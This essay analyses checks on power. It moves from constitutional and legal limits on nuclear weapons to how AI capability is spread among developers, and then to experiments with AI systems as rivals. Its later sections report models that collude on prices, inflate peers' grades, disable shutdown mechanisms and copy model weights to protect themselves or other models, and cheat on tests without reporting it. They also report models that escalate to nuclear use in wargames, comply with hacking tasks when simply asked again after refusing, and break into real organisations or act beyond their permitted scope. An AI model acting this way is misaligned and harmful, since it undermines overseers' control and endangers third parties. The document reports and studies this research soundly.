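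Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that the Constitution put two checks on war. Congress must debate and declare it, and a large part of the population must then agree to fight it. She finds the second check in the Second Amendment, which she reads as spreading military power across the whole people. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions without a vote in Congress and with the help of very few soldiers. Scarry concludes that the weapons are incompatible with the Constitution and that the country must dismantle them.

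A defender of the present system can answer that Congress votes on funding for the arsenal every year and sometimes refuses part of it. In 2005, it ended funding for a new "bunker buster" warhead. Voters also know that the president they elect will control the bomb, and they can elect people who will change this arrangement if they dislike it. They have not made changing it a priority, although 61 percent of respondents in a 2023 poll said they were uncomfortable with it.

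The answer is fairly convincing for the arsenal, which Congress does supervise, though often inattentively. It is much less convincing for the use of the weapons, because a vote to buy a warhead is not a decision to fire it, just as funding an army does not declare war. Scarry's reading of the Second Amendment has persuaded few lawyers, but her argument about soldiers does not depend on it. A nuclear war requires the cooperation of fewer people than an invasion does. AI could also reduce the number of people needed to use other kinds of force, a concern Forethought raises in its study of coups.

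### Constitutions that ban the bomb

Palau, a Pacific country with fewer than 20,000 people, wrote its constitution in 1979, when the United States still administered the islands. The constitution prohibits the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons in Palau unless three-quarters of voters approve in a referendum on that specific question. The United States wanted a defence agreement, the Compact of Free Association, that would let its ships and aircraft visit without revealing whether they carried nuclear weapons. The compact would also give Palau independence and a great deal of money.

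Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990. Support ranged from about 61 to 73 percent, always short of the threshold for approval. After the third vote, with 72 percent in favour, Palau's president declared the compact approved, but the Supreme Court ruled that it was not. In August 1987 the government held a referendum to lower the threshold. A group of women challenged the result in court but withdrew their suit amid threats, after gunmen had killed the father of a prominent opponent of the compact. They filed again the next year and won.

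In 1992 voters amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the compact, and in 1993 they approved it with 68 percent of the vote. The agreement took effect in October 1994. The United States promised not to use, test or store nuclear weapons in Palau, but it may still send ships and aircraft there without disclosing what they carry. A very small country's constitution thus delayed a superpower for more than a decade and secured a lasting concession on storage. The constitution had this effect because Palau's courts upheld it against their own government and because the United States wanted a signed agreement.

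Such bans have faced less pressure in other countries. Lithuania's 1992 constitution barred weapons of mass destruction and foreign military bases from its territory. A 1999 Austrian constitutional law prohibits making, storing, moving, testing or using nuclear weapons in the country and bans nuclear power stations. The 1987 Philippine constitution commits the country to a policy of freedom from nuclear weapons "consistent with the national interest", which leaves the government some room to decide what the policy requires.

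Belarus shows how a constitutional commitment can be undone where there are no independent courts or free elections. Its constitution stated the aim of making the country a nuclear-free zone. President Alexander Lukashenko removed those words through a referendum in February 2022, days after Russian troops entered Ukraine from Belarus, and in 2023 he announced that Russian nuclear weapons had begun to arrive. None of these countries had nuclear weapons of its own to give up when it adopted its ban, and no nuclear power has put a comparable ban in its constitution.

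### The World Court

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion of July 1996 is not binding, but it remains the most authoritative statement on the question. The judges found no treaty or custom that banned the weapons completely. They agreed that any use would have to obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. From this the Court concluded that using the weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

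That conclusion split the judges seven to seven, and the president of the Court broke the tie. Three of the seven dissenters voted against it because they thought the weapons were unlawful in every case. The exception for national survival matters because every nuclear power can claim that its arsenal serves that purpose. But all fourteen judges agreed that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

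The Marshall Islands, where the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce that duty. In 2014 it filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to take part. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases without considering whether those countries had broken the duty. It held that no legal dispute had existed at the time of filing, because the Marshall Islands had not first made its complaint clear enough to each country. The judges divided eight to eight in the British case, and the president again had the deciding vote.

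A clearer letter of complaint might have fixed the problem, but in 2017 Britain first changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, excluding most cases about nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands had also sued in an American court. An appeals court rejected that claim the same year, holding that judges could not enforce the treaty's disarmament clause and that the matter was a political question.

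### Where the law stopped

The disputes that judges settled usually involved an identifiable party who had suffered harm or had a project at stake, an opponent that was a company or a regulator, and a court that could take a year to rule without making matters worse. A launch order has none of these features. No one would have standing to challenge it until the missiles had landed, and the evidence about whether it was justified would be secret. Law has therefore governed possession, secrecy, licensing and liability quite thoroughly, at least for private parties, but has left decisions about use almost entirely to the executive branch.

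Nuclear law is a real precedent for the first group of questions, which covers much of the dispute over AI. Courts have time to review a refusal to license a data centre or a claim for damages. The precedent is poor for military and police uses of AI, because the only checks on using nuclear weapons are one person's discretion and some officers' duty to refuse illegal orders. A state that copied this arrangement would keep powerful AI out of private hands but leave its own leader nearly free to use it. To do better, legislators would have to set conditions on use before the executive took possession. Congress could have done this in 1946, when it decided who could make nuclear weapons, but it set no rules for their use.

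## How widely AI capability is spread today

A balance among private holders needs several of them to be roughly equal in capability and independent of one another. The best public measure for comparing their capability is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person.

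### The leading developers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) shows it scoring 174 on the index, 5 points above the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals a little over four months of progress at that pace. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly caught up, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two together at the top of the index.

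A lead of a few points deserves little weight. Epoch refits the whole scale as new results come in, which changes published scores. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, listed GPT-6 Astra at only 166 points, three fewer than its later score, and that difference is equivalent to two and a half months of progress. Lee also found that the leader varies by subject, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering.

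The table shows the best model each of ten developers had released by 2 August 2026, with Epoch's scores. The last column converts the score gap into time at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
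| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 |
| Mistral | France | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 17 |

Epoch's scores for the top models have a margin of error of about three points either way, so they don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, or how the four developers near 154 compare. Rankings also change quickly. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166.

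So far this fits Dwarkesh's forecast of lasting competition, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set every record on the index since March 2023.

### Open-weight models

People outside the leading companies can have their own strong model only if somebody publishes one. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the last earlier day on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag was the time between those two days. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

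This standard is generous, since an open model could lose 94 comparisons in 100 and still count as level. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't train towards, so even the longer estimates may understate the lag.

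Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap more recently, using a different index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grew by a day every day after that. Open models will therefore look closer to closed ones just after a big open release than just before it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, also notes that the gap resets with each release cycle.

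The lag in hacking ability is similar or slightly longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on breaking into a set of simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February 2026 and its overall ability similar to that of one from December 2025.

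These estimates come from different tests, and most put open models three to seven months behind closed ones. That is close enough for open models to be useful competitors. It is also close enough that a dangerous ability in a closed model could appear within a year in a model anyone can download.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the original. In its 2025 report on its R1 model, DeepSeek compared two copies of a mid-sized open model. It trained the first by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, and the second on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy solved 47 percent and the second 73 percent.

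In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a large scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. DeepSeek's R1 model learned largely by attempting problems, so that company, at least, can make its own advances.

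If the American official is right, the short lag is weaker evidence for a balance of power than it looks, because followers that train their models on answers from the leaders' models need the leaders to keep selling those answers. If the leading companies kept their best models to themselves, those followers would fall behind just when others most needed a counterweight.

### Who owns the chips

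Hardware is more concentrated than the scores suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Transformer's article *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and the resulting lead in models at about seven months.

Having seven to ten times as many chips thus gives a lead of well under a year, perhaps because followers copy the leader's methods and train their models on the outputs of the leader's models. But a model's test score measures what one copy can do. An owner of 100,000 chips can run a hundred times as many copies as an owner of 1,000, whether to search for software flaws or to design weapons, so two parties with the same model may be very unequal in a conflict. New computing capacity also doubles every nine months, so anyone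 who can't keep buying chips soon has a much smaller share of the total.

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's designs accounted for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the rest. Besides TSMC, production depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make almost all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and on ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells the machines for printing the finest circuits. Export controls keep many of the best chips out of China, though not all. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth there through Malaysia.

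The leading developers also depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from larger companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google competes with Anthropic but also invests in it and supplies it with chips. Such arrangements are common in business, but a company would find it hard to act as a check on another that supplies its compute.

### What developers keep back

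Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and Epoch notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable ones, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. Developers also have versions of their commercial models without the safeguards that apply to customers. OpenAI tested such a version of GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company's previous best model had scored 78.5 percent.

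In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so much better at hacking that the company would not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The first members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. AISI counts Mythos Preview's improvement among the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

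On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For about two months before that, one company had decided who could use a new capability to defend themselves. This was probably better than selling the model to everyone in April, since criminals would have got it on the same day as hospitals. But a water company or foreign government that Anthropic left out had no one to appeal to. A less scrupulous developer could have kept the model secret and used it for its own ends.

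OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI saw a comparable jump in that model. Competition keeps either company from monopolising the ability for long, but each still decides whom to serve. Anthropic has continued to restrict access. In November it sold Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but reserved Mythos 5.2, a less guarded version, for vetted groups, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*.

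### Attack and defence in software

The theoretical models suggest that when attackers and defenders both increase their effort, defenders eventually benefit if they can find and fix nearly every flaw. Recent evidence shows that much can go wrong between finding a flaw and fixing it.

Firefox is open-source software, so anyone can read a security fix in its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which researchers gave such fixes to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to build and would have required only one click from the victim.

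Suppose that users get an update ten days after the fix appears in the code. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. If they need a month to work out an attack, the update arrives first. If a model can do it in a day, users are exposed for nine days. Browser makers can respond by shipping updates faster or by hiding fixes until they ship, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to do either.

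Open models also make attacks cheaper. AISI's largest simulated break-in has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full attempt cost about $85 with the closed models AISI tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress. Safeguards hardly interfered, and when DeepSeek's model refused a task, asking again usually got it to comply. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-run company.

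Defenders have also benefited. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, says this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

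Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse. The CSIS podcast *Trump’s Draft AI Preemption Order, EU AI Act Delays* discusses Anthropic's 2025 report that a group backed by China had used Claude for a sophisticated espionage campaign. Anthropic could at least see the activity and ban the accounts, but nobody can do that to a group running downloaded weights on its own machines.

Stewart points to Epoch data in which cyber incidents stayed flat after Fable 5 came out in June. That is mildly reassuring about the first few months. It could mean that defenders are keeping up, that criminals are slow to change their methods, or that the worst intrusions are still undiscovered. On present evidence, wide access seems to help organisations that can patch within days and to hurt those that can't, which include much of the world's essential infrastructure.

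### Attack and defence in biology

The evidence on biology is thinner, and the best of it concerns older models. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent. The open-weight Kimi K3 has since scored about ten points higher than o3 on the ECI. The index doesn't measure virology, but a model with comparable knowledge of the subject can probably now be downloaded.

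A model that answers laboratory questions well may not help people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks imitated steps in making a virus from its genetic code. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, and the difference was not significant. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Today's best models are also about two years ahead of o3 at the usual rate of progress.

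Safeguards are also uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. Defenders gain less than attackers from the same open model, because biological defenses can't be updated overnight like software. Nobody has shown that open models have made a biological attack more likely, but if they become good enough to guide a novice, wide access will probably help attackers more than defenders.

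### Many users and few owners

Stewart cites an Epoch estimate that nearly two billion AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could soon be running. The number of agents or users is a poor measure of how many people hold independent power. Customers of a closed model rent it, and its developer can monitor them, change the model or cut them off. AISI rightly lists these abilities as safety benefits of closed models, but they also mean that even a billion subscribers can't limit the company's power.

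Nobody can take back a downloaded copy of an open model, but people still need a machine that can run it. Ergo would fit on a portable drive, but running it takes far more memory than a home computer has. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A year of progress equals 14 points, or nearly three doublings in the length of task a model can handle. An individual with a good home computer might therefore have AI that can handle tasks about a seventh as long as the best company's AI can.

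AI capability today is therefore closer to an oligopoly than to being widely spread. Three companies lead, several more are within a year of them, and a much larger number of people hold older or smaller models. The three leaders can keep one another from dominating the market, which benefits customers. They are less able to restrain a government. All three are subject to the same one, which used an export-control order in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

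More AI companies would probably not be a better check on the state because, as Dwarkesh argues, a government needs only one willing vendor. If each company independently refused an abusive government request half the time, all of them would refuse one time in eight with three companies and about one time in a thousand with ten.

### If AI speeds up AI research

These lags will hold only if followers can keep improving at about the leaders' pace. Some evidence suggests that they can adapt when the pace changes. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to models trained to reason at length before answering. Open models lagged by about three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in early 2026, so followers lost only a little ground. But the new method was easy to imitate. OpenAI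 sold access to its first reasoning models, and by Raschka's measure DeepSeek matched them with an open model 130 days later.

If AI doing the research caused the acceleration, it could be harder to follow, because the leader would not need to sell the model that does the research. Suppose a company 5 points ahead doubles its pace to 28 points a year while its nearest rival continues at 14. A year later the lead is 19 points, which the rival would need sixteen months to cover at its own pace. If the company used its best model only internally, outsiders comparing released models might see no change. If the rival got the same speed-up a few months later, the gap would widen only until then.

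No index of published models can show which of these is more likely. Lambert (2026) discusses self-improving AI with the head of Epoch's insights team in the podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, and says both speakers are very unsure where the field is heading. RAND reached a similar view in a paper on American strategy. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, the paper recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the next phase is unknown.

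## Experiments with AI systems as rivals and counterweights

Even if several AI companies remain roughly equal, they can check one another only if their systems have different weaknesses and each company controls its own systems. Researchers have begun to test both conditions, mostly by putting language models into simulated markets, workplaces and wars. Other evidence comes from security tests in 2026, during which several companies' models broke into real organisations.

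### Whether different companies' models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public collections of test results and a CV-screening task. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some agreement had an obvious explanation, as with two Meta models built on a common base. But a Google model and one from a smaller company, Writer, agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and no public information links them. More accurate models also overlapped more in their errors. This is a problem for a balance of power, because the companies close enough to the frontier to check one another are also the most likely to have models that make the same mistakes.

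*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong answers to these at random, the most popular wrong answer to each question would have drawn about 23 percent of the models. On one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer, and on six more 36 of them did. A few of these questions may have a faulty answer key, in which case the models agreed on the correct answer, but that is unlikely to explain the much wider overlap in the 2025 study.

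If three companies' models each miss 10 percent of attempted cyberattacks and their misses are independent, all three will miss one attack in a thousand. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about one in twenty, and adding a fourth company's model with the same blind spot would hardly help. The evidence for shared blind spots comes from exam questions and mostly from models that are now old, and models that share gaps in knowledge may not share a tendency to disobey.

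Models that start with different answers may also abandon them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models give more weight to a majority opinion when it is labelled as coming from their own group. The favouritism was strongest towards a majority of AI systems, although the models did not discount a human majority. Nobody outside the developers can tell whether training caused this.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

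AI systems set up as rivals can also stop competing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms. In the original experiments, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 sold similar products in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each could see past prices and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. They were not told to collude and could not communicate with each other, yet they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly innocuous changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how far above that level they went. The researchers found that the models kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

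Similar behaviour has appeared in other markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models chose how much of several products to make and divided the market between them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, which showed that learning programs much simpler than language models could arrive at high prices by trial and error.

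A seller that keeps its price high because it expects a rival to retaliate against a cut is doing roughly what deterrence theorists want states to do. The pricing experiments therefore give some support to the idea that AI rivals could restrain one another without a common authority. Such restraint could also harm outsiders, as it did the customers, who had no part in the arrangement. AI companies that relied on similar restraint might, for example, avoid publicising one another's safety failures. The experiments don't show that they would, and the simulated markets lacked the new entrants and competition authorities found in real ones.

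### Whether one AI system would report another

Developers already use models to check other models, but this fails if the checker protects the model it is checking. Researchers at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether this happens with seven models from six companies, in a study described in Fortune by Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Each model worked for a fictional company, where it graded another model's output or managed the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down.

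Nobody had asked the models to prevent a peer's shutdown, but all seven sometimes tried. They inflated the peer's grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a good working history with the peer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The models gave some protection even to peers that had been uncooperative. Most models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials with a peer present and in 1 percent when alone.

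Kahn notes that Google DeepMind had attributed earlier findings of self-preservation largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, said that her prompts did not do this. But they led each model to a record of how well it had worked with the other one, including a trust score out of ten, which may have suggested a role for it to play.

A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, ran five of the models 50 times in each condition. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different numbers when they tested it again. When the replication replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job, the results did not change significantly in the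 four models tested. The models seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. This is less worrying than solidarity among AI systems, but it would still make them poor inspectors of other AIs.

Some models do favour models from their own family in other settings. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models into seven situations in which they could help another agent, for instance by giving up computing time or by comforting it after an abusive review. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate when the other agent was labelled as a member of their own model family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. Averaged across settings, the gaps were as large as 13 percentage points. Cassel and her colleagues at Anthropic stress that no one has linked this consideration to collusion against human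 oversight. If there is a link, a competitor's model would be a safer checker than a second copy of the same model.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested reporting more directly. The study gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so no honest solution could pass every test. It covered seven models, and all three agents in a team ran on the same one. In a third of the teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did. The two Claude models mentioned this to the user in 90 percent of their final reports, and the other five models did so in about 6 percent. One of those five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its silence is not evidence about its loyalty either way. The other four usually read the message but did not report it. Telling half of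 the teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat made little difference to reporting.

The teammate's confession also changed how some agents behaved. DeepSeek's model cheated in 78 percent of cases when the teammate was silent, 98 percent when the teammate confessed to cheating, and 45 percent when the teammate said it had reported the problem honestly. The Claude models never cheated. Whether AI systems restrain one another depends heavily on which models they are, and a weak model can copy bad behavior from the system it works with.

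### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers began testing language models in wargames before the models were good at them. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary countries, with options ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most models occasionally jumped to extreme violence.

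Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used stronger models and a longer game. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear-armed states through 21 crises, for 329 turns in all. A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced what it intended to do, which could be a bluff.
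3. It chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other side's choice.
4. The game revealed both actions and gave territory to whichever side had escalated further.
5. A nuclear move sometimes went wrong and became more extreme than the model had chosen. Only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for battlefield targets. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which that model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further.

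| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser nuclear move that an accident escalated into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

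Threats rarely worked. The opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats, alerts and strikes, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. Credible threats didn't reliably prevent nuclear use either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they went 40 turns without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

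These results are weaker evidence about deterrence than the headline figure suggests. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that used nuclear weapons lost some of its forces, but the scoring did not count civilian deaths. Every game also began with one state pressing for an advantage, so the games can't test Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons keep such crises from starting. The 25 percent figure would be more informative if compared with the rate at which opponents backed down after conventional attacks.

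Models look much more cautious when they make one decision at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios written by experts, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the difference from Payne's 95 percent comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games averaged about 31, and a 2 percent chance at each one would produce nuclear use in 47 percent of games. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rewards in his game and from responding to an opponent who is also escalating.

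The benchmark's more troubling result is that models give inconsistent answers. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea but 10 percent when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models a fixed story of nine rounds of rising tension and changes only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Deterrence requires each side to anticipate how the other will respond, which is hard if the other side's AI adviser gives different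 advice when asked the same question again.

Most of these games have two players, but dispersal would produce many. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler game in which models repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game in war. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. Some increase would be expected because one more player could attack, but if the players acted independently and the third changed nobody's behaviour, the increase could be at most about 15 points. The third player may therefore have made the others slightly more likely to attack, but the difference is too small to be sure.

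### From games to real rivalry

The pricing results probably carry over best to real use, because a company could give a model the same job with much the same instructions. The oversight experiments are also fairly close to practice. Song's team found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied another model's weights even when it ran in software that businesses use to build agents.

The nuclear games are the furthest from real rivalry. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use the weapons, and those humans would have families and cities to lose. The games are better evidence about the advice a government might get from a model than about what the government would do with it. They are even weaker evidence about AI companies, which mostly compete for customers. The models Payne tested are also several generations old.

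All of these experiments are sensitive to the wording of their prompts. If one sentence can change the result, the experimenter may have caused the result by including that sentence. The same could happen outside experiments, because military officers and sales managers also write prompts and are unlikely to test each one for side effects. A model may also behave differently because it suspects that it is being tested. In 2026, models reasoned that they were in a simulation when they were in contact with real organisations.

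### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the company later found a fourth incident. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking ability without the safeguards it gives to released models. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

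Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described everything as simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a rebuilt version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what those rates imply, because the rebuilt test really was a simulation.

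Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK's AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Scientific American reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one sequence, Mythos 5 used methods that AISI considered potentially deceptive to try to get a real software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it.

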